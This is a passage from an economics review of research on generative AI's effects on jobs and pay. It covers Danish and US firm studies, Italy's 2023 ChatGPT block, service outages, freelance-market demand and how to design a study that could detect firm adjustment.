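$$\hat{\delta} = \underbrace{E[Y_2(1) - Y_2(0) \mid D = 1]}_{\text{effect on adopters}} + \underbrace{E[\Delta Y(0) \mid D = 1] - E[\Delta Y(0) \mid D = 0]}_{\text{self-selection}}$$

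Suppose that without AI, adopters would have grown by 6 percent and other firms by 2 percent, and that AI lowers adopters' growth by 4 percentage points. Both groups then grow by 2 percent, and the estimated effect is zero. If firms instead adopt AI because they are in trouble and need to save on wages, the estimate includes job losses that AI did not cause.

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) raises four problems with these comparisons: self-selection, poor measurement of adoption, anticipation, and effects on firms that did not adopt. These problems are serious enough that the main studies contradict each other. In Denmark, one study finds no effect on employment and another finds a fall of 8 percent. In the United States, two studies use employment figures from the same data company, but one finds that junior jobs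 fell by 9 percent at firms that adopted AI, while the other finds that they rose by 12 percent at the firms that spent the most on it.

### Pay and hours of Danish chatbot users

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistics agency to survey workers in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers, from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so strict labour law is unlikely to explain a lack of job cuts.

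The comparison group for pay was people in the same occupations who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage them to. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged it earned about 9 percent more than this group, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Records show that the users already earned more before ChatGPT's release, and the gaps did not change measurably afterwards. Someone with data only for 2024 might have mistaken these gaps for an effect of AI.

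The month-by-month estimates rule out changes in earnings of more than 3 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard's main figure, a limit of 2 percent, comes from a regression that also adjusts for the trend in users' pay, which was already rising slightly faster than non-users' pay before ChatGPT. They found no effect among daily users, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, or workers in any single occupation, though the occupation estimates are much less precise. Almost 98 percent of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

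Users did change occupation more often. By December 2024, the time they spent working in their current occupation had risen by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users. Chatbots may have helped people move into work they had not done before, or people who had just changed occupation may have found chatbots especially useful. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. That difference is weak evidence about AI's effect, because people often change occupation for better pay, and most of the other workers had stayed in theirs.

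The result for occupation changes also raises doubt about the 2 percent limit. When Humlum and Vestergaard estimated those changes with the regression that removes a trend, the effect for 2024 was only 1.3 percent of a full-time job. They explain that the regression fits the trend to data from before and after ChatGPT's release, so it absorbs part of an effect that builds up gradually. It could also absorb part of a gradual change in earnings, so 3 percent is the safer limit.

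The survey also misses people who had lost their jobs, because everyone in the sample was still working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. So Humlum and Vestergaard used the government records to follow people who had worked at the respondents' workplaces before chatbots arrived, including those who later left. Hours changed no differently for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbots than for people from workplaces that did not.

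### Jobs for young people at adopting firms

About 43 percent of the Danish workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged it changed no differently from hours elsewhere, and the estimates rule out an effect of more than 2 percent. Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, as in the American payroll study, but it did not fall more where employers encouraged chatbot use.

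The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of jobs at encouraging workplaces. Even a fall of that size at every such workplace would have lowered the overall share by only

$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

The actual fall from October 2022 to December 2024 was about 0.6 points, so employers' encouragement of chatbots can account for at most about a quarter of it, assuming the encouragement didn't affect other workplaces.

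The Danish estimates are more informative than most findings of no effect. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared the job losses that such findings can't rule out with the working time that people say AI saves them. In the Danish case, young workers' job losses could equal as much as about 35 percent of the time saved, assuming that older workers keep their jobs and that people who take up chatbots because of encouragement save as much time as other users. In two comparisons of American occupations, Meng and Chen could not rule out job losses equal to all of the time saved.

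In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a clear fall in junior jobs in the United States. The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, covers about 281,000 firms and uses online professional profiles and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio Labs. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for an "integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

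From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors, while juniors already working there became less likely to leave.

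Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes anything that affects both equally, and again found a fall in junior jobs of about 9 percent. An ordinary hiring freeze at every level could also explain this, because it would still reduce junior jobs most, as Iscenko and Curto Millet argued for young workers. The regression controls for freezes across a whole industry, but not for one limited to the industry's most technology-minded firms, which might have hired too many people in 2021. Junior jobs in highly exposed occupations also fell by about 7 percent relative to junior jobs in less exposed ones, which is better evidence that AI was involved.

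Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found job growth instead. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which sells financial software to businesses, and Simon works for Revelio Labs. They linked Ramp customers' payments to AI suppliers with Revelio's workforce data for 21,559 American firms. Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee grew their headcount by 10.2 percent and their entry-level headcount by 12 percent. The other adopters saw no significant change.

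In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used the same Danish employment records as Humlum and Vestergaard but found that employment fell at firms that adopted AI. Differences between countries therefore may not explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger's result differs from Humlum and Vestergaard's. The three economists, who work at Denmark's central bank, studied about 4,000 firms that had answered an official survey on technology. Over two years, employment at firms that first adopted AI in 2023 dropped about 8 percent below its earlier trend, relative to firms of similar size in the same industry that never adopted. Hourly wages did not change. The fall was concentrated among people under 30 and the highly educated, and it came from reduced hiring.

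### What counts as adoption

The studies disagree partly because they sort firms in different ways.

| Study | Adopters | Comparison group | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots | Workplaces that don't encourage them | None detected |
| Bonin and colleagues | Firms that reported first using AI in 2023 | Firms that never reported using it | −8% overall |
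| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertised for an AI integrator | Firms that did not | −9% for juniors |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Firms that spent at least \$100 a month on AI for three months | Firms that reached that level later | +12% for entry-level jobs at heavy spenders |

Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, asks whether a firm has adopted AI if 1 percent of its staff use it, or 10 percent, and whether free versions count. The share of firms counted as adopters depends heavily on the answer. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, 3.7 percent of firms are adopters. A Census Bureau survey that Kharazian and colleagues cite found 18 percent of American firms using AI around the end of 2025, while the survey of executives found 78 percent.

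Many of Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison firms must therefore have been using AI without advertising for anyone to install it. If a share $m$ of the comparison firms uses AI with the same effect $\delta$ as the adopters, then

$$\text{estimate} = (1 - m)\,\delta$$

If $m$ is one half, a true fall of 18 percent in junior jobs would appear as 9 percent. Doubling the measured fall probably overcorrects, because a few employees using a chatbot on their own should change a firm's hiring less than a planned reorganisation does.

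The Danish workplace comparison is diluted too. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided or taught them, 41 percent of workers had used one at work and 7 percent used one daily. With encouragement alone, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. So encouragement went with only 11 more daily users per 100 workers. If only daily use affects employment, and does so in proportion to the number of users, a limit of 2 percent on the difference between workplaces leaves room for an effect of up to

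$$\frac{2\%}{0.11} \approx 18\%$$

at a workplace that went from no daily users to all daily users. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and the employer's own chatbot, but even there only 28 percent of workers used one daily. Their result is good evidence that encouraging chatbots did little to employment by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about what happens when a firm rebuilds its work around AI.

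Encouragement also seems to differ from adoption in the usual sense. Schroeder and Lodefalk found that AI adoption among Danish firms depends strongly on a firm's size, its digital equipment and its workers' education, but in Humlum and Vestergaard's data, firm characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard take this to mean that otherwise similar firms made different choices, which would make comparing them fair. The low figure could also mean that workers' answers are a noisy measure of what their employers were doing, though colleagues at the same workplace tended to give the same answer.

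The studies also differ in firm size. The 3.7 percent of firms that advertised for an integrator employ about 16 percent of the workers in the data, so on average they are roughly five times as large as the other firms. The firms that Kharazian and colleagues studied are Ramp customers, which probably lean towards technology and office work. A large company that hires specialists to automate entry-level tasks and a growing software firm that buys subscriptions for its engineers could easily change their hiring in opposite directions.

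A firm's headcount can also rise while it buys less labour from outside. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's records to study firms that had relied heavily on freelancers. These firms cut freelancer spending by \$1 for every 3 cents they added to AI spending, and that cut would not appear in their headcount.

### Self-selection into adoption

Self-selection is the most likely reason for the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found. They acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so they compared adopters with firms that adopted later. That works if the timing of adoption is unrelated to a firm's plans. But a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions and begin hiring in the same month. Firms that have not yet reached that stage would then be a poor guide to how the start-up would have grown without AI.

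The intensity measure makes this worse. It divides AI spending in the first three months by the number of employees just before adoption. A firm with 50 employees that pays \$30 a month for each of them has an intensity of \$30. If it immediately hires ten more people and buys them subscriptions too, its intensity rises to \$36. Fast-growing firms are therefore more likely to count as heavy spenders, even if they use AI no more per person than other firms.

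The fall that Bonin and colleagues found could come from self-selection in the other direction. They extended each firm's trend from before 2023 and measured how far employment departed from it. Suppose adopters had been growing by 6 percent a year and other firms by 2 percent, and that in 2023 the adopters slowed to 2 percent as well. After two years, adopters would be about 8 percent below their old trend even if AI had no effect. Employment in fact kept growing in both groups. The estimates for the years before 2023 are close to zero, but this only weakly supports parallel trends because the method had already removed each firm's trend for those years. The fall was concentrated among people under 30, but a general slowdown in hiring would produce that pattern too.

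Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, and comparing workers within the same firm avoids this problem. Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, linked American tax records on wages to a compulsory Census Bureau survey that asks firms about AI. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, they compared workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations with their colleagues in the same year. After adoption, the exposed workers' wages grew 2 to 3 percent faster, and they were no more likely to be laid off. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected everyone at the firm equally, but not the effects of a rise in demand for the exposed occupations that had nothing to do with AI.

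The average includes losses at some firms. At firms that were cutting jobs, exposed workers' wages did about 5.5 to 7 percent worse. This doesn't show that AI caused the loss, since firms may shrink because of AI, weak sales or both. Most of the AI in the study also predates ChatGPT. Chequer and colleagues have linked newer records for firms that use chatbots but have not yet published the results.

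Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, tried to correct for firms' self-selection into adopting AI. Using data on more than 12,000 European and American firms, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms and used only the part of its adoption that this rate predicts. A Belgian manufacturer's orders don't affect how many American manufacturers use AI, so the predicted part should not reflect the firm's own reasons for adopting. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. The method would still fail if a worldwide boom in some industries had raised both AI use and hiring.

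An experiment would be more convincing. Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and track their employment for months or years. Firms that received the discount would use more AI for a reason unrelated to their prospects, so the comparison would be closer to the boatlift than anything researchers have now.

### Anticipation and effects on other firms

The decline in junior employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. The researchers suggest that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do later. Employers who expect to need fewer juniors in two years have a reason to hire fewer now, since training people and then dismissing them is costly. Hosseini and Lichtinger add that the decline may be temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

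Their event study aligns firms by the quarter in which each first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment at adopters did not differ significantly from that at other firms during the eight quarters before. The fall began about two quarters after that quarter and reached 8 percent after eight quarters. So adopters do not seem to have cut junior hiring long before they started adopting AI, at least not more than other firms did.

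The comparison can't detect a response to expected AI effects if all firms respond alike. If every employer in an occupation reads the same news about AI and cuts junior hiring by 5 percent, adopters and non-adopters change equally and the estimate is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such a shared response as one possible reason why early-career jobs fell in Denmark whether or not employers encouraged chatbot use. A weak economy would look the same in their data. The Danish result shows that encouragement did not drive the decline, but not whether news about AI did.

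Competition between firms can distort the estimates in either direction. If adopters win customers or staff from firms without AI, the comparison group shrinks and AI appears to create jobs. Some of the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found could have come from other firms' losses. By contrast, Bonin and colleagues found that employment grew at firms that never adopted AI, with no visible effect on Danish employment as a whole. They think the people adopters did not hire found work elsewhere, so part of the 8 percent gap may be growth in the comparison group.

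Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects must have been small in their data. In their model, adopters can affect the pay and employment of others only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither changed. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but it doesn't cover anticipation. AI can also affect non-users in other ways. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

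Humlum and Vestergaard have more direct evidence. Together, the 11 occupations accounted for about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark both before and after ChatGPT. A large loss of work across these occupations would have noticeably lowered that share, though a loss confined to young workers might not have.

### Time to adjust

None of these studies follows firms for much more than two years after adoption. On the two-step curve used earlier, an eventual job loss of 10 percent would have reached only 1.1 percent by then, too small to distinguish from zero even with Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates. Many of the Danish employers had also used AI for less than two years, because they restricted ChatGPT at first over worries about confidential data and mistakes. The records end in December 2024, before agents were in common use.

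Most of the studies measured outcomes such as pay, hiring and headcount, and did not observe how firms reorganised their work. Kharazian and colleagues knew what firms spent on AI and which kinds of staff they added, but not what the staff did with it. Bonin and colleagues tracked hires and departures. Chequer and colleagues used firms' own reports of changes in staffing and skills. In the 2023 survey, 83 percent of firms using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 10 percent said their workforce had grown and 6 percent said it had shrunk.

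Hosseini and Lichtinger came closer by comparing the tasks listed in job advertisements. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. In their theory, AI could also protect junior jobs by helping juniors take over some senior work, but they found little sign of this. However, advertisements describe what firms want from new staff, which may differ from the work those staff actually do.

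Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers and found that about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, even without any initiative from their employer. Where the employer had taken some initiative, the figure was about 17 percent. Roughly a third of the new tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the firm's work. Legal staff, for instance, wrote rules for its use. Of all chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks.

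These answers offer a plausible reason why hours did not fall. If workers fill the time they save with other work, a firm can change much about how it operates without employing fewer people. But the answers would also fit a firm that has not yet decided how to use the saved time and will later hire fewer people. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it included questions about new tasks only once, in late 2024. A difference-in-differences estimate of how tasks changed would require asking the same workplaces the same questions before they adopted AI and again several years later.

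## Sudden losses of access to AI and online freelance markets

Although firms choose whether to adopt AI, a regulator's block or a server failure can cut off their access at a time they didn't choose. In spring 2023 Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while neighbouring countries kept it, so researchers can compare places much as Card did. Studies of the block have found conflicting results on whether programmers produced less without ChatGPT, and none measured jobs or pay. Freelance websites provide another kind of early evidence, because clients there can stop buying a service within days. Demand for writing, coding and design on these sites fell relative to other work soon after AI tools for those tasks appeared.

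### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy the same day. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Like the boatlift, the block came with almost no warning and had nothing to do with local demand for labour. It also left other countries as a comparison group, whereas the release of ChatGPT was worldwide. But the block took away a tool that people had been using for only four months, so it provides evidence about the effects of losing access to AI rather than gaining it.

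In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used time-stamped public records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare the output of about 1,800 programmers in Italy with that of 6,400 in Austria and France. On the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to publish a release, a version of a program ready for others to download. The effect disappeared over the next three working days.

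That 50 percent is a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.2 points, or 9 to 91 percent of the average. This drop was the only statistically significant result among eight estimates for those two days, which covered four measures of activity for each of two groups of users. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if there were no real effects.

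A year later the two economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days on each side of the block. Overall output did not change significantly, but among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 8 percent. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers faulty code that took a long time to fix.

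Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They matched Italian users with similar users in France and Portugal, using 16 weeks of data on 88,022 users across the three countries. Italian users' output, counted as new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4 percent during the block. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users who had joined most recently and did not change significantly among the rest.

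| Study | Comparison countries | Window | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | 2 working days on each side | −50% in the chance of a release, for users with an affiliation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days on each side | No overall change; +8% for newer users |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for the newest quarter |

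Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a time to observe an effect on software projects, which go through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their estimate for the first week of the block is −7.9 percent, so the two teams' results conflict even over the same days. The teams define inexperience and output differently and study different countries, and any of these differences could contribute to the conflict. Until it is resolved, both results for inexperienced programmers remain uncertain.

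The 6.4 percent also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Bonabi and colleagues report Italy's output in each week relative to the other countries, with the last week before the block set to 1. The average is 1.042 in the first four weeks of the data, 0.993 in the four weeks just before the block, 0.953 during it and 1.008 afterwards. Comparing the block with all eight earlier weeks gives

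$$\frac{0.953}{(1.042 + 0.993)/2} \approx 0.936$$

which is the published fall of 6.4 percent. Comparing it only with the previous four weeks gives a fall of about 4 percent. Italian output had already slipped by nearly 5 percent before the block, although none of the weekly differences was statistically significant. The rebound once ChatGPT returned is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the fall itself, because a continuing decline would not have reversed at that moment.

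### Getting round the block

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches in Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than the control on a 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was roughly 10 percent higher. These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but they don't measure how many programmers succeeded.

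To check whether VPNs had distorted their result, Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first week of the block, when they assumed few people had a VPN. The estimate hardly changed. But the jump in searches on the first working day suggests that many people had already found a way round the block by then.

They also tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, which the block did not affect. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects that used only languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in projects that used only other languages. Some programmers switching to Copilot would explain the smaller drop, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

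Workarounds shrink the estimate. If a share $u$ of programmers had been using ChatGPT, a share $v$ of those users got round the block, and losing the tool changes a user's output by $\tau$, then

$$\text{estimate} = u\,(1-v)\,\tau$$

Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment which found that Copilot raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26 percent. Losing a tool that useful would lower output by about 21 percent, so average output would fall by 6.4 percent only if about three in ten programmers lost ChatGPT and found no substitute. That share seems high for a four-month-old product that people could still reach with a VPN, so the true effect may be closer to 4 percent or less.

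### What people lose when AI disappears

Even a precise estimate from the block would not be the effect of adopting AI with its sign reversed. Suppose a firm's output depends on whether it has AI and on whether it has reorganised its work to use it:

| | Old methods | Methods built around AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 90 |
| With AI | 105 | 120 |

A block soon after the firm starts using AI lowers output from 105 to 100, or about 5 percent, while a block after the firm has reorganised lowers it from 120 to 90, or 25 percent. Neither figure matches the long-run gain from AI, which is 20 percent. The Italian block came so early that it probably measured something like the 5 percent. A similar block today would largely measure how badly firms cope with losing a tool they have come to depend on.

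Employment is even harder to study this way. Most people expected ChatGPT to return to Italy, and few firms would hire a permanent writer or programmer to cover a gap of a few weeks. If researchers had found no change in employment in April 2023, they would have learned little about whether AI replaces workers. The block supports stronger causal conclusions than most comparisons of adopters and non-adopters, but only about the short period when firms keep their staff and methods mostly fixed.

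### Italian companies and financial analysts

The block also affected firms that did not write software. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in share prices between Italian companies more and less exposed to AI, then compared it with the gap among similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the block, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the others. The loss was larger for smaller and newer companies. VPNs may have helped these firms less than they helped independent programmers, because listed companies often restrict what staff can install or connect to.

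A loss of 9 percent is far too large to reflect four weeks of lower productivity. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4 percent of its value if it earned nothing at all for four weeks. Investors may instead have feared lasting restrictions on AI in Italy, which would explain why the exposed companies' shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, but something else could have hurt technology firms that month. Either way, the 9 percent figure mostly measures investors' expectations and can't be converted into a loss of output or jobs.

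*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most closely matched comparison. It compares financial analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who forecast earnings for the same Italian firm, so news about the firm could not explain a difference between them. During the block, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts, and their accuracy fell. Software that detects AI-written text also indicated that they were using AI less, a check that was not possible in the GitHub studies. This drop in AI use makes it more believable that losing ChatGPT caused the changes in their forecasts, at least for people whose employers controlled their computers.

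### Outages and other restrictions

Service outages cut off ChatGPT's users in every country at once, so researchers compare the hours of an outage with normal hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) did this for eight major outages between February and August 2023 in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. During the outages, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent lower than average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. Investors had little time to find a substitute, and the timing of a technical fault should have little to do with the stock market. If heavy use on busy trading days had caused some outages, the true effect would probably be larger than 6 percent.

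Later work uses more outages but still studies investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours to study whether AI leads small investors to make the same trades. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that adds outages of Claude and Gemini. Outages suit studies of trading because exchanges record trades by the second, whereas firms don't change their headcount over an outage of a few hours.

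A diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), asked office workers and other professionals to go without language models for four days and then interviewed them. The method can show which parts of their work had come to depend on AI. But the study had no comparison group, and the participants knew their access would return.

Countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, such as China, Russia and Iran, are a poor comparison group for studying its release. China abandoned its strict Covid controls within days of the release, and Russia was at war. Some people in these countries also had access to ChatGPT anyway. When OpenAI tightened its restrictions on developers in mainland China and Hong Kong in July 2024, people there were already using VPNs and third-party apps to reach ChatGPT, the journalist Wency Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Developers were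 connecting their software to OpenAI's models through servers abroad. A researcher could compare Chinese firms that relied on OpenAI with those that used Chinese models, but would need to know how many lost access and how quickly they switched. Economists do not yet seem to have made this comparison for employment or pay.

### Freelance work after ChatGPT

On a freelance website, a client posts a task, workers apply, and the contract often ends within weeks. The client can then decide again whether to pay a person or use AI. In ordinary firms, that decision mostly comes up when someone leaves. Suppose clients reconsider half of their freelance work each month, while 3 percent of a firm's jobs fall vacant each month. After five months, clients have reconsidered

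$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

of the freelance work, and employers have reconsidered

$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%$$

of the salaried jobs. A short window therefore misses much less of the response in freelance work.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 79,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest online freelance markets, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2 percent fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and their earnings fell by 5.2 percent. The average freelancer studied earned about \$200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly \$10 a month.

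They repeated the comparison for designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in spring and summer 2022. Jobs fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent. An unrelated event could explain both results only if it hit designers at that time and writers half a year later. That is possible, since interest rates were rising throughout, but less likely than a coincidence affecting only one group.

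The actual losses may have been larger, because Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023 and their data leave out anyone who had already closed an account. But the data also leave out work outside Upwork, where some freelancers may have made up part of the loss.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) measured clients' demand directly by counting job posts on a large freelance site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the study covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. It also reports that posts fell by 30 percent for writing and 21 percent for software and web development. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived, according to *Using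 the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers.

A 21 percent fall in posts can be compatible with a 2 percent fall in jobs per freelancer. If posts and hires both fell by 21 percent and about a fifth of freelancers left the site, those who stayed would each have about 2 percent fewer jobs. Demirci and colleagues found that competition for the remaining posts increased, so departures probably do not explain the whole difference. Their window was also three months longer, and clients may have cut posts that would never have led to a hire.

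Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and had an AI model classify each group as work that AI could replace, could complement or would not affect. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, according to the literature review in *Payrolls to Prompts*. Total demand on the site rose after ChatGPT's release, with all of the growth in the other two categories. Comparing shrinking categories with growing ones therefore overstates the loss of work across the site.

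Workers can also move between categories. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell sharply in the parts of the freelance market most exposed to ChatGPT, but it also found evidence that the tool helped freelancers move into programming. Like moves between occupations, such moves make the relative loss of earnings look smaller.

The studies disagree about which freelancers lost most. Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record protected people, and some evidence that top freelancers lost more. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes Teutloff and colleagues as finding that, in fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices. Both findings could be true, because a strong record in copywriting helps little if clients stop buying copy, while experience in machine learning has become more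 valuable.

These results don't carry over directly to salaried jobs. Hui and colleagues explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that an employee does several kinds of tasks, such as meetings and dealing with clients, and AI might take over only some of them. A client who hires a freelancer has already separated one task from the rest. Freelancers can also lose work to a firm's own employees who use ChatGPT, so a fall in freelance demand need not mean fewer salaried jobs.

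### Replacing freelancers with AI subscriptions

Freelance websites do not show whether clients who stopped hiring started paying for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* could check this using Ramp's records of its customers' card payments and bank transfers. The study covers firms that were paying for freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, and follows them until the third quarter of 2025. It counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending.

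From late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, freelance sites' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had used freelance sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. To connect the two changes, the study divided firms into four groups by how much of their spending went to freelance sites before ChatGPT, and compared the more exposed groups with the least exposed. For each dollar that freelance spending fell compared with the least exposed group, AI spending rose by 3 cents in the most exposed group, as mentioned earlier, and by 30 cents in the next group.

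The 3 cents is probably too low as a measure of what it costs to replace freelancers with AI. The study also reports that the most exposed group's freelance share fell by 15 percentage points and its AI share rose by 0.8 points, relative to the least exposed group. That gives

$$\frac{0.8}{15} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5 cents. The difference may come from rounding or from the way the study summarises its simulations, but either figure leaves out the time employees spend using AI, the engineers who set it up and payments to other suppliers such as Google. If an employee needs an hour to do with AI what a freelancer did for \$100, the firm's main cost is the employee's hour.

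A more serious problem is that the study selected firms while they were using freelancers. Many would have stopped anyway once their projects ended, and freelance spending could fall furthest at the firms where it was highest. The most exposed group already had unusually high freelance spending in late 2021, which the study describes as a possible pre-trend. Comparing it with the least exposed group does not correct for this, because that group's freelance spending was too low to fall by nearly as much. If AI caused only half of the 15-point drop, the ratio would double to about 11 cents.

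The study covers almost three years after ChatGPT's release, so it shows more of how firms adjusted than the Italian block could. Firms clearly moved money from freelance sites to AI suppliers, and AI probably explains some of the fall in freelance spending. But the payment records do not show whether AI, existing employees or new staff took over the freelancers' work, so they cannot be used to measure how much labour the firms saved.

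## How to design a study that can detect firm adjustment

Most of the studies above either followed firms for only a few years or recorded jobs and wages but not how firms changed their work. A study that could detect firm adjustment would follow thousands of firms for ten years. It would measure each firm's exposure to AI from its payroll before 2022, record when the firm adopted AI, and track hiring, tasks and equipment as well as jobs and wages.

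*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) contains the closest existing plan. It describes how to measure AI's effect on productivity using Statistics Canada's confidential business records. Agyekum first tested the method on 20,000 simulated firms with a known AI effect built in. The results show which steps work and which can go wrong, but they are not evidence of AI's effect on real firms.

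### Effects and dates

The plan should specify the effect to be estimated at each date, since AI's effect is likely to build gradually. The main estimate could be the change in employment since 2022 at the most exposed fifth of firms, relative to the least exposed fifth in the same industry, measured in 2024, 2027 and 2032. A second set of estimates would be based on the number of years since each firm adopted AI.

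Researchers should fix these dates before they see the results. If AI has no effect, but a researcher tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 14 percent instead of 5. Agyekum plans to register the hypotheses, sample rules and tests before looking at any outcomes.

A study should estimate the effect separately for each year, as in an event study. One group of Agyekum's simulated firms adopts an earlier kind of AI between 2017 and 2021. Their estimated productivity is 1.5 percent lower in the year of adoption and 2.5 percent higher a year later. Averaging the two years gives a gain of 0.5 percent, which doesn't show the early loss or the recovery.

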